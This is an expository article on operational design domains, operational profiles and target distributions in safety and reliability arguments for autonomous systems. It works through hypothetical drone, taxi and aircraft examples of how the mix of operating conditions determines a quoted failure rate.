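# Operational design domains and target distributions in assurance arguments for autonomous systems

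## What an assurance case claims about the environment

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Railways, military aircraft and submarines have had such cases for decades, and developers of automated road vehicles now write them too.

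Two descriptions of the environment matter most for an autonomous system. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the system's makers designed it to operate in. The target distribution is the mix of environments and missions for which they claim a particular failure rate. If a company describes its vehicle's ODD in detail but leaves the target distribution unstated, any failure rate it quotes has no definite meaning.

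### Claim, argument, evidence, context

European regulators once relied mainly on prescriptive codes, and operators claimed safety by complying with them. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) traces the move away from such codes to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform and Clapham rail disasters. The companies involved had paid some attention to safety but had failed to show that they had thought it through. Regulators responded by requiring operators to make their own case for safety.

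Kelly divides a safety case into requirements, argument and evidence. Adelard, a safety consultancy, calls the requirements "claims", and that term has remained in use. A claim states a property of the system, for instance that a drone fails on fewer than one flight in a thousand. The evidence might be a log of several thousand test flights. The argument explains why those flights can be used to predict failures on next year's flights. Kelly reviewed a number of safety cases and found that writers often neglect the argument, supplying hundreds of pages of fault trees without explaining how they bear on the claim. The environment matters to the argument because test flights are informative about future flights only to the extent that both take place in similar conditions.

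"Context-free safety is impossible to argue", Kelly writes, so a safety case has to state its context. He invites the reader to try arguing that a house-brick is safe. A brick that is harmless in a garden wall can kill if it falls from a scaffold. The official definitions include context. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of *Safety Case* requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". BSI, the British standards body, uses almost the same wording to define *safety case* in its vocabulary for automated vehicles (2023). Kelly expects the scope section of a safety case to state the system's expected lifetime and what the argument leaves out, such as sabotage. Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram language he describes, has a separate symbol for context, which the writer attaches to the claims that the context limits.

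The context is harder to pin down for autonomous systems. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss et al., 2020), a report from a series of research workshops, observes that the environments of such systems cannot be confined within clear boundaries and evolve, sometimes abruptly. It concludes that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and that anyone making one should state how sensitive it is to shifts in that context.

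A claim that a system is reliable must specify an environment, just as a claim that it is safe must. This holds even for software that has a fixed response to each input. A frozen program does not wear out, and a deterministic one always responds the same way to the same input in the same state, but whether it will fail in use is still uncertain. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) attributes this uncertainty to not fully knowing which inputs trigger a failure and not knowing which inputs the program will receive. Two people can therefore run the same program and face different chances of failure, because one of them more often gives it inputs that trigger a fault.

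### Three domains

A domain is a set of conditions. Any particular situation is either in it or outside it.

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road-vehicle automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, J3016, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The first edition, published in 2014, used the term "driving mode", which SAE later replaced with "operational design domain". SAE now advises against the old term as imprecise because it excludes many of the conditions that characterise an ODD. The current definition covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as well as traffic and road features that must be present or absent. For example, SAE describes a driverless vehicle that may operate only within a certain military base, only in daylight and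 at no more than 25 miles per hour. All these conditions must hold at once, so at dusk the vehicle is outside its ODD even if it is on the base and moving at walking pace.

The ODD is a design decision. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, points out that the manufacturer sets the ODD in light of its technology, intended use and business model, and that a third party cannot work out the complete ODD by testing the vehicle (AVSC, 2020). SAE International adds that revenue and risk management, as well as technical limits, may shape the boundary. Including a condition in the ODD therefore shows that the designers intended the system to operate in that condition, but is not yet evidence that the system can handle it.

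The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a taxonomy of attributes for specifying an ODD. FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, follows the standard in defining the target operational domain as the conditions in which people will expect the system to operate. This domain describes the place of deployment, and some of its conditions may lie outside the ODD. FAME's *Current operational domain (COD)* (2024), also following ISO 34503, defines the current operational domain as the conditions that currently exist in the system's immediate vicinity.

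Designers built a hypothetical inspection drone to fly by day and night, in rain and icing, and in wind up to 12 metres per second. Those conditions are its ODD. A utility buys it to inspect power lines on a coast where the wind exceeds that limit on some days. The coast in all its weather, including those days, is the target operational domain. At ten past nine one evening, the current operational domain is darkness, drizzle and a wind of 7 metres per second at one pylon.

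People confuse the three terms. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) lists the other two as known synonyms of ODD, although the same glossary defines each of them differently. If they were synonyms, a system could never be outside its ODD, and much of a safety argument would be about a situation that could not occur. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins asks a developer to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The second and third requirements make sense only if current conditions can fall outside the ODD.

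### Three distributions

The drone's ODD includes icing but does not specify whether icing will occur on one flight in a thousand or one in five. A distribution does, by giving each kind of condition a share, with the shares adding up to 1. One can derive a domain from a distribution by listing every condition whose share is above zero, but the domain is not enough to recover the shares. Hawkins reports a proposal by Koopman and Fratrik that an ODD description should also record the expected distribution of things a vehicle will meet, including rare ones such as toll booths and police traffic stops. The SAE definition does not require this.

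The idea of writing down the shares is older than the ODD and comes from telephone software. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, presented the operational profile at a conference in 1992. The better-known article that followed, *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993), describes it as a quantitative characterisation of how people will use a system. Musa wanted developers to focus their work and tests on the operations people used most. His slides (Musa, 1999) give the profile of a telephone service in which answered voice calls to customers without a pager make up 0.18 of all operations, unanswered ones 0.17 and fax calls 0.15. The shares of all the listed operations add up to 1.

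To apply this to a drone or a car, assessors must first decide what to count. A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as a trip, a mile, an image or a mission. A demand class is a group of demands of one kind, such as night flights, and no demand belongs to more than one class. A mission environment is the surroundings, weather and task that the system meets on a given mission, and similar mission environments go into the same class. For a system that runs continuously, assessors count exposure in hours or miles instead, and Zhao warns that figures in different units are not interchangeable. For example, if icing flights last twice as long as the others, they make up a larger share of flying hours than of flights.

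The operational profile describes how often each class of demand occurs in actual use, which nobody knows exactly before deployment. The people who write the assurance case choose the target distribution, and their claim holds only for that distribution. They normally try to make it match the operational profile, using methods that range from usage logs to expert judgement. The test distribution is the one from which the tests were drawn. All three can stay within the same ODD and still differ widely.

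### The weighted sum

The probability of failure per demand is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn at random from a stated distribution. With $K$ demand classes that together cover every demand, it is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\theta_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of demands that belong to class $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the probability that the system fails on a demand from that class. Zhao gives the version for individual demands: go through every possible demand, pick out those on which the program fails, and add up their probabilities of occurring. Grouping the demands into classes turns this into the formula above, which Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply to systems built from several language models. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021)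 has the same quantity for image classifiers, as the probability of misclassifying an input drawn from the operational profile.

Each term is a product, so a high failure probability can contribute little to the total and a modest one can contribute a lot. Zhao illustrates this with Adams's study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

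The hypothetical drone example shows the same effect, with environments in place of faults. Each flight counts as one demand, and all the numbers in the table are made up. The operator does not fly the drone on gale days, which are outside the ODD.

| Flights | Failure probability | Share at first | Contribution | Share later | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.0001 | 70% | 0.00007 | 66% | 0.000066 |
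| Night | 0.0005 | 20% | 0.0001 | 20% | 0.0001 |
| Rain | 0.001 | 9% | 0.00009 | 9% | 0.00009 |
| Icing | 0.02 | 1% | 0.0002 | 5% | 0.001 |
| All flights | | 100% | 0.00046 | 100% | about 0.00126 |

When 1% of flights meet icing, the drone fails about once in 2,200 flights. Icing then rises to 5% of flights, perhaps because the utility starts winter inspections, and the drone fails about once in 800. A claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 flights has become false, although the drone and its ODD haven't changed and every flight in both periods lies inside that ODD. Icing's share of expected failures rises from 43% to about 80%.

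In the same example, the ODD alone constrains the failure probability only loosely. The overall probability is a weighted average across the classes of flight, so depending on the mix it could be as low as 0.0001 or as high as 0.02, a factor of 200. A developer who refuses to name a distribution can still make an honest claim, but only the one for the worst class, one failure in fifty flights. Alternatively, the developer can shrink the ODD. Excluding icing and scaling up the other shares to fill the gap lowers the probability to about 0.00026. The operator then gives up one flight in a hundred at first and one in twenty later, and the drone or its operator has to recognise icing reliably.

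The raw failure rate in testing can be higher or lower than the failure probability for the target distribution. If engineers fly the drone equally often in all four classes, they should expect it to fail on 0.54% of test flights, about twelve times the figure for the original mix. If they fly only on clear days, they should expect 0.01%. Engineers can still estimate the target failure probability from the first campaign by calculating a failure rate for each class and weighting it by that class's target share. They can't do this with the clear-day campaign because it has no data on icing.

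Each $\theta_k$ in the formula also depends on the mix of conditions within its class. "Icing" covers both a thin film of frost and freezing rain, and if the mix changes, the failure probability for the class changes while every share in the table stays the same. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore ask the assessor to define the classes so that demands within one class are of comparable difficulty. Their own case study, in which language models read the official hazard statements for chemicals from saved web pages, suggests that this is hard to do. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash made no error in 18 runs on substances with one hazard statement and failed in 7 of 69 runs on substances with several. With the declared profile of 20% and 80% for the two classes, simple proportions give a failure probability of about 0.08, and swapping the two shares would lower it to 0.02. But all seven failures came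 from a single substance, so the rate for the harder class depends heavily on how often that substance appears.

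## Describing the operating domain

Someone has to list icing as a condition before anyone can work out what share of flights will meet it. An ODD specifies a set of attributes, such as wind speed or road type, and a range of values for each. It also specifies which combinations of values are allowed and whether the system may operate in conditions that are not listed.

DRIVE PILOT, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives a car in dense motorway traffic, has a fairly short ODD, which Shakeri (2024) summarises in *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains*, a set of slides for the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The driver can activate the system only on an Autobahn with at least two lanes and no tunnels, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h and with visible lane markings. In heavy rain, heavy fog, a snowstorm or a construction site, the system prompts the driver to take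 over. Anyone can check the 60 km/h limit with a speedometer, but people may disagree about whether rain is "heavy" unless the manufacturer defines it with a number.

### Attributes and ranges

Authors of a road-vehicle ODD can start from a published taxonomy, which is a list of attributes arranged as a tree. A British specification from 2020, PAS 1883, informed the ISO 34503 taxonomy, and BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into guidance on using the international standard. ISO puts three attributes at the top of the tree:

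- Scenery elements have a fixed location. They include roads, junctions and traffic lights. A bridge that opens for ships is scenery too, because it stays in the same place even though its state changes.
- Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, lighting and data connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the things that move, namely other traffic and the vehicle itself.

Each of these branches further. Scenery includes the "drivable area", which has sub-attributes for road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. The author must supply an objective measurement for every attribute used, such as the radius of a curve.

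Without such numbers, the same word can refer to different conditions. In an example from ASAM, an association that sets standards for automotive development tools, rain is heavy when it exceeds 5 mm an hour and its drops are more than 1 mm across. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) sets the threshold at 7.7 mm an hour and has no condition on drop size. Rain that falls at 6 mm an hour in drops more than 1 mm across is therefore heavy only by ASAM's example.

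The author also has to decide how far down the taxonomy to specify attributes. Under ISO 34503, including an attribute also includes all its predefined sub-attributes, so a short description can cover more conditions than a long one. "Rainfall" alone, for example, includes cloudbursts. If the system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, the author has to specify that. Likewise, a geofenced zone includes everything inside it that the author doesn't explicitly exclude.

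ISO wrote its taxonomy for road vehicles. *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2025) proposes one that covers both air and land, and grades environments from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging). A single grade is easy to communicate, but two environments graded D may be difficult for different reasons, and a drone that copes with one may fail in the other.

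### Combinations

Shakeri uses set notation to show how attributes combine. Let $R$ be the type of road and $T$ the time of day, with possible values

$$\mathcal{D}(R) = \{\text{motorway}, \text{regional}, \text{rural}\}, \qquad \mathcal{D}(T) = \{\text{day}, \text{night}\}$$

The product $\mathcal{D}(R) \times \mathcal{D}(T)$ is the set of all pairs that take one value from each, and it has $3 \times 2 = 6$ members. When a car is on a regional road in daylight, its current operational domain is the pair (regional, day). If the designers think the car can't handle rural roads at night, they remove (rural, night) and keep the other five pairs as the ODD.

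Separate ranges for road type and time of day can't exclude only the pair of rural roads and night. The designers would have to exclude all rural driving, losing two pairs, or all night driving, losing three. An ODD therefore needs conditional rules as well as ranges. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

Some of these rules follow from regulation and from the choice of sensors. UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping, permits speeds of up to 130 km/h, but at that speed it requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres. Shakeri compares this requirement with what different sensors can detect in different conditions and derives the rule that a car with only cameras may drive at 130 km/h by day but must drive more slowly at night.

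The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with five values each give $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ combinations. Testing each for one minute would take more than 18 years of continuous running, and an eleventh attribute with five values would raise that to about 93 years. Engineers can therefore test only a fraction of the combinations, and each attribute they add to make the description more precise reduces that fraction.

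### Permitted or forbidden by default

No author lists every condition, so the description needs a default for those left out. A permissive ODD lets the system operate in any condition the author has not excluded, while a restrictive ODD lets it operate only in conditions the author has included. ASAM illustrates the difference with a blank description, which allows every attribute in the taxonomy if it is permissive and none if it is restrictive.

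The restrictive default is safer for an assurance case. If a permissive ODD omits lane width by mistake, it allows any lane width in the taxonomy, and ASAM's example is a lane 1.5 metres wide, too narrow for most cars. The same mistake in a restrictive ODD would keep the car off the road until someone corrected it. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) leaves permissive definitions out of its formalisation for now. But a restrictive ODD that applies ISO's rule about sub-attributes still allows anything below a listed attribute unless the author excludes it.

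### Making the description machine-readable

An ODD language sets the rules for combining a taxonomy's terms into a description of an ODD. ASAM released version 1.0.0 of its language, OpenODD, in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). It consists of a data model and several file formats, including spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. Software can translate an ODD from one format to another. Engineers can also write the ODD in ASAM's language for test scenarios, so that the ODD and the tests use the same terms.

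The concept paper that preceded the standard compares an ODD to a database query. For any situation, a program looks up the value of each attribute and returns true if the situation is inside the ODD and false otherwise. ASAM wanted the language to give one of these two answers even for uncertain or fuzzy situations, and it made units compulsory for everything except pure ratios. With such a description, a test engineer can check whether a planned scenario belongs in the test set, and a data scientist can see which scenarios a revised ODD has added or removed.

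ASAM also wanted data scientists to be able to look up how often a system will encounter a scenario, so that they could weight test results by that frequency, as in the formula for failure probability. But the concept paper lists probability as an optional element.

The language used for machine-readable descriptions will change, which is a risk because people will make safety decisions with those descriptions. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) recommends tying every ODD to one version of the language and showing users any change in meaning when they move the ODD to another version. Suppose a new version adds freezing rain as a sub-attribute of rain. Under a rule like ISO's, every existing ODD that includes rain would then include freezing rain, even though nobody had edited the ODD or tested the vehicles on ice.

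### Why ranges describe a box

An ODD defined by a separate range for each attribute includes every combination of values within those ranges. In operation, some combinations are more common than others because the attributes depend on one another, and some never occur. For example, an ODD that allows temperatures up to 35 °C and also allows snowfall includes snow at 35 °C, and engineers would learn nothing about operation by testing that combination.

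Other parts of the box are harder to fly in than any single limit suggests. Suppose engineers test the inspection drone in a 12-metre-per-second wind on dry days and in icing on calm days, and it passes both tests. The ranges also allow icing in a 12-metre-per-second wind, which nobody has tested. In those conditions, the drone needs more thrust, but its iced rotors produce less.

Difficult conditions also tend to occur together. Suppose strong wind and rain each occur in 10% of hours. If they were independent, they would coincide in 1% of hours. If it rains during half of the windy hours, they coincide in 5%. An engineer who multiplied the separate frequencies would underestimate how often they coincide by a factor of five.

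*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) calls the parameters and their ranges a "taxonomy" and the relations between them an "ontology". According to the paper, some ranges are obvious, but the relations can be almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as weather. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) likewise argues that complex ODDs need more general structures than trees.

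A convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, improves on the box because it can cut off unwanted corners. But a convex shape that contains two conditions also contains everything on the straight line between them. A drone without de-icing equipment might fly well at 5 °C and at −25 °C in dry air, but badly just below freezing, where ice builds up on its rotors. Any convex region that contains the two good conditions also contains some of the bad ones. *Defining Operational Conditions* instead constructs the region from recorded data, which reflects the real correlations between conditions. Shakeri warns against defining an operational domain as the sum of the conditions that systems have encountered so far, because that would include only what is already known.

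### A data-centred description for aircraft

Aviation engineers have long described operating conditions with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) extend this practice to machine learning components. They describe an ODD by its environmental parameters (such as air temperature), its operational parameters (such as altitude), and the health of the system (such as whether it must keep working after a sensor fails). For each parameter, they want a range and, where relevant, the distribution of its values over time.

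Each layer of the design has its own operational design domain (ODD). In one example, the ODD of the component that contains the machine-learned model covers take-off at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and at speeds up to Mach 0.4. The engineers have too little data from below sea level, so they restrict the model's ODD to sea level and above. The component must then stop inputs from lower altitudes from reaching the model.

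Kaakai and colleagues sort the data a model may receive into categories. The examples in the table refer to the model's ODD.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at a limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, inside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
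| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 ft below sea level |
| Inlier | Outside the ODD, but moved inside by a data error | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Apparently inside the ODD because a parameter is missing from it | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

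Their definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case, but all their examples have two parameters at their limits.

Kaakai and colleagues draw the take-off region as an irregular pentagon that leaves out the infeasible corner of the box. The limits can also exclude conditions they should cover. Heavy cargo aircraft, for example, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to include them, the ODD is too small, and the mistake becomes apparent when a cargo aircraft takes off.

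Novelty is the most troublesome category. In the example, the designers specified altitude and speed but left out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft with the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number, and the model responds as if the aircraft were at Mach 0.225. That figure is unrealistic, since 30 °C of extra warmth at that altitude would lower Mach 0.3 only to about 0.28, but the reasoning still holds. Both parameters in the ODD have ordinary values, so a monitor that checks them will accept the input. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if engineers could detect novelty while the system was running, they would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. Sometimes the model's output falls outside its permitted range and reveals the problem, but engineers can't rely on that.

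The framework comes from a committee that is preparing guidance for certifying such components, and engineers have applied it to collision avoidance and the spacing of landing aircraft. According to the paper, validation is expected to rest largely on committee consensus and, eventually, endorsement by regulators. The paper does not report that the categories helped anyone find a missing parameter.

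### York's operational domain model

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "operational domain model" for any kind of autonomous system. The model defines the scope within which developers can demonstrate that the system is acceptably safe when operating autonomously. This is stricter than SAE's definition of an ODD, which concerns the conditions in which the designers intended the system to operate.

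Developers first define what the system does autonomously. A robot that delivers packages around an office, for example, may depend on people to load it. Then they write the domain model, which records their assumptions about where, when and in what conditions the robot will work. The model has to cover things the robot will encounter even if they have nothing to do with its deliveries. Finally, they describe operating scenarios within the model, such as the robot and a member of staff approaching the same corner from different corridors.

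The guidance describes choosing the right level of detail as a major difficulty. A model that lists only "walls" omits that some are glass, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect glass. The model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults, because their differences affect safety. But each added distinction multiplies the combinations, and too many make the analysis unmanageable. Hawkins and colleagues give no rule for how much detail is enough, and they expect developers to revisit the question as they learn more about the design and the scenarios.

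Developers must then validate the model by checking that its scope and level of detail are appropriate. They document the results in a report, which must later support the safety argument's claim that the model includes every element of the environment that could affect safe operation. Hawkins and colleagues do not describe a method for establishing this. For the scenarios, they recommend simulation, comparison with data from systems already in use, and review by a range of experienced people. Developers could apply the same checks to the domain model, but these checks cannot show that the model is complete.

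### Attributes nobody listed

Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, compiled an inventory of things that a self-driving car's validation should cover, based on their experience with a variety of projects. They started from a list by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that names road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". Much of their inventory is about what "other" might include:

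- Conditions: electromagnetic interference, blue stop signs, lanes that change direction by time of day, temporary traffic rules for a hurricane evacuation, and maps that are out of date.
- Objects: funeral processions, street dining, draft animals, spilled cargo, low-flying aircraft, and harmless things that can confuse a sensor, such as a bouncing drink can.
- Events: a passer-by directing traffic, an attempted carjacking, a flock of animals crossing, and an object that stays still when everyone expects it to move.

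Koopman and Fratrik add the vehicle's own manoeuvres and its faults, and they count smashed insects on a sensor and a tanker half full of liquid as faults. They argue that developers must, in principle, address every combination across the four groups, either by making sure the vehicle can handle it or by declaring it out of scope. They warn against dismissing a combination as unlikely, because a fleet that drives a million miles a week will meet a once-in-a-million-miles condition about once a week.

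Most of these items have an obvious place in ISO's taxonomy once someone has thought of them, but a few do not. For example, ISO divides dynamic elements into the vehicle itself and "traffic agents", meaning anyone who uses a road, and a mattress falling off a lorry is neither. ISO allows authors to add attributes for such objects, but only if they think of them first.

A restrictive default forbids only conditions that are in the taxonomy and that the author has not included, so it gives less protection than it seems to. If the taxonomy behind the inspection drone's ODD has no entry for electromagnetic interference, the ODD neither permits nor forbids it, and no monitor checks for it. This could matter a great deal because the drone works next to power lines. ASAM considers an ODD complete when every attribute in the underlying taxonomy has been classified as inside or outside the ODD, but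 acknowledges that the taxonomy can never be exhaustive.

Validation can still reduce the problem. Developers can go through an inventory like Koopman and Fratrik's and record a decision about each entry. If they exclude an entry, such as funeral processions, they also have to explain how the car will recognise it in order to avoid it. They can also look for failures that the listed attributes don't explain. If the drone loses its heading on three flights, and the wind, rain and light on those flights were the same as on hundreds of successful ones, something else must have differed. Engineers can use the flight logs to find it only if the logs happen to include relevant data, such as the distance to the nearest cable. Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to find missing parameters in this way during testing, ODD validation or service.

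None of this can show that the description is complete. Koopman and Fratrik call their inventory "almost certainly incomplete", and add that a car could handle every item on it and still be unsafe. Some combinations of factors may cause dangerous behaviour even though the developers have dealt with each factor separately. Their most practical advice is to choose a limited ODD, so that many of the items never arise.

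In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) see a deeper problem for systems that use machine learning. People write domain descriptions in terms of what they notice and find difficult, such as fog, rain and road layout. A neural network processes arrays of numbers, and what is difficult for it may be something no person would think to list. They show a picture of street art on a building that an image-recognition model classified as a bus. They think refining the human description further would at best fix a few more gaps and at worst give developers false confidence. They propose examining the trained network to find out where it works, and using the gaps to design monitors and other safeguards. The paper is a short position paper without experiments, and they say they are unsure how feasible this would be. Someone would still have to translate the network's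 gaps into terms safety engineers can use.

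## Choosing the target distribution

The inspection drone's ODD permits icing, and the utility buying the drone wants to know how often it will fail. Someone therefore has to estimate what share of flights will encounter icing, and do the same for every other class of demand.

Building an operational profile takes work, but less than one might expect. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, cites John Musa's estimates from telephone software. He estimated that a project in which ten developers write 100,000 lines of code over 18 months needs about two person-months to build the profile, or roughly 1% of the total effort.

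### Where the shares come from

Logs of a similar system are the most direct source for the target distribution. If a new controller replaces an old one, engineers can record the old one's inputs and replay them to the new one. They don't have to describe the distribution, because the recording is a sample from it.

But logs reflect the conditions operators chose to work in. If pilots of the previous drone stayed home whenever ice was forecast, their logs contain almost no icing, and the utility may be buying the new drone to fly on those days. A new system can also change its own inputs. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a new controller may steer a plant into states the old one rarely reached, and that users change their habits when they get new functions. Logs also contain few rare events. In one of their examples, a plant has needed an emergency shutdown only ten times, far too few for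 a test campaign. They would still run those ten cases to guard against a flaw in the method that generates the rest.

Researchers also collect naturalistic driving data by fitting cameras and sensors to ordinary people's cars and recording their everyday trips. Airlines similarly record routine flights. Such data include details that few other sources have, such as how closely other drivers cut in. The people at the controls bias the data. Volunteers may not drive like everyone else, and drivers partly create the situations that the cameras record. For example, an automated car that leaves a longer gap in front than the volunteers did will probably meet more cut-ins.

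Weather and traffic records cover the hours when nobody was flying or driving, so they can correct some of the bias in logs. They describe a place, however, and the assessor needs to know what the system will meet there. Let $w_c$ be the share of hours in which condition $c$ holds, and $f_c$ the number of flights per hour that the operator makes in that condition. The share of flights that meet $c$ is then

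$$p_c = \frac{w_c f_c}{\sum_{j} w_j f_j}$$

Suppose icing conditions hold for 4% of hours. If the utility flies twice as often in icing as at other times, because ice brings down power lines, 7.7% of its flights encounter icing. If its pilots avoid ice and fly only a fifth as often in icing as at other times, the share is 0.8%. The shares differ by a factor of about nine even though the weather is the same.

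Planners can estimate $f_c$ before the system exists by mission analysis, which means breaking the intended work into missions and phases and counting them. But the planners are counting missions as planned, and operators may abort flights, divert them or find uses that nobody planned for.

Where no data exist, assessors rely on expert judgement. Littlewood and Strigini trust it more for equipment that controls a physical plant, which engineers understand well, than for systems that people interact with closely. Judgements about how people will use a new system often turn out wrong.

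Most profiles combine several of these sources. For the drone, planners could set the share of storm inspections, meteorologists could supply the weather during them, and logs could supply the details of each flight. Engineers can then use a statistical test, such as the chi-squared test, to check whether the generated test flights match the intended mix. A good match shows that the generator works, but only data from actual use can show whether the intended mix is right.

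### Miles, trips and hours

The shares also depend on what the assessor counts. In an invented example, a fleet of driverless taxis makes 800 city trips and 200 motorway trips a day. A city trip covers 3 miles in 15 minutes, and a motorway trip covers 30 miles in 30 minutes. The software fails once in 8,000 city trips and once in 10,000 motorway trips.

| Unit | City share | Motorway share | Units per failure, city | Units per failure, motorway | Units per failure, fleet |
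|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 80% | 20% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 8,333 |
| Hour | 67% | 33% | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Mile | 29% | 71% | 24,000 | 300,000 | 70,000 |

The three figures for the fleet all correspond to the same 0.12 failures a day. But the failure rate in city driving is 1.25 times that of motorway driving per trip and 12.5 times per mile. An assessor who weights the per-mile failure rates by shares of trips rather than miles gets one failure in about 29,000 miles instead of the true figure of one in 70,000.

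A company can also lower its failure rate per mile without improving its software. If the fleet doubles its motorway trips, failures rise from 0.12 to 0.14 a day, but the distance between failures grows from 70,000 miles to about 103,000.

Littlewood and Strigini advise choosing a unit for which the failure rate is roughly constant. If most of a car's failures happen while passengers get in and out, trips are the natural unit, because a longer trip adds little risk. If failures arise from whatever the car meets along the road, miles or hours fit better. Some systems need two units. A nuclear reactor's control system runs all the time, so its failure rate should be per hour. If it also has a protection function, that function needs a probability of failure per demand.

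A demand can also be too short. If assessors count each minute as a demand, an hour of fog supplies 60 demands, but assessors learn much less from these than from 60 separate encounters with fog. When the parts of a mission depend on one another like this, Littlewood and Strigini recommend treating the whole mission, or a self-contained phase of it, as one demand.

### Conditions that occur together

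Windy hours are often rainy too, so a test generator needs a profile that gives the frequency of each combination of wind and rain (their joint distribution), not just separate frequencies. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a generator given only that 45% of hospital patients are men and 10% are pregnant will make 4.5% of its test patients pregnant men.

Errors in a drone's profile are harder to spot because icing in a strong wind is possible, so the profile can be wrong only about how often it happens. One remedy is to make the distribution of one variable depend on another. For example, Littlewood and Strigini suggest drawing the time of day first, then the temperature from a distribution for that hour.

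With more variables, there is soon too little data to estimate how often each combination of values occurs. Six attributes with five values each have 15,625 combinations, and a year of hourly weather records has 8,760 entries, so many combinations would have no entry even if the records were spread evenly. Engineers can avoid estimating each frequency by replaying whole recorded days, which preserve how wind, temperature and rain occurred together, but the tests then contain only the days someone recorded.

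Modellers can also generate new sequences with a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability of moving from each state to each possible next one. A simple weather model might move from dry to drizzle and from drizzle to freezing rain. The next state depends only on the current one, so the model can leave out important history. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a fully depressed brake pedal may mean that a car is waiting at a traffic light or that its driver is making an emergency stop, and what happens next is very different in each case. The modeller can split this state into two, but each such split makes the chain more complicated.

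### Fitting a density to images

No one can list the possible inputs to a camera and give each a share. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, instead estimate a probability density, a function that is high where inputs are common and low where they are rare. They use kernel density estimation. Given $n$ recorded inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each consisting of $d$ numbers, the estimate at a point $x$ is

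$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_j}{h}\right)$$

The formula centres a small bump $K$, such as a bell curve, on each recorded input and adds the bumps up. The result depends heavily on the width $h$, because narrow bumps give almost no probability to anything except the recorded inputs, and wide ones blur common and rare inputs together. A small region's share is roughly the density at its centre multiplied by its volume.

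This works well in two dimensions but badly in the hundreds or thousands of dimensions of raw pixel data. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a variational auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a few numbers and can approximately rebuild the image from them. They use 8 numbers for handwritten digits and 16 for small colour photographs. They then estimate the density of the compressed images, divide the compressed space into cells, and assess only the most probable cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs.

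Weighting the cells by density changed the average chance of misclassification in some of the experiments. In a toy problem with points in a square, it raised the average from about 0.0030 to 0.0049, because the classifier made most of its errors in the crowded middle of the square. For slightly altered images of digits, it lowered the average from 0.107 to 0.037. For the photographs, it hardly changed the average.

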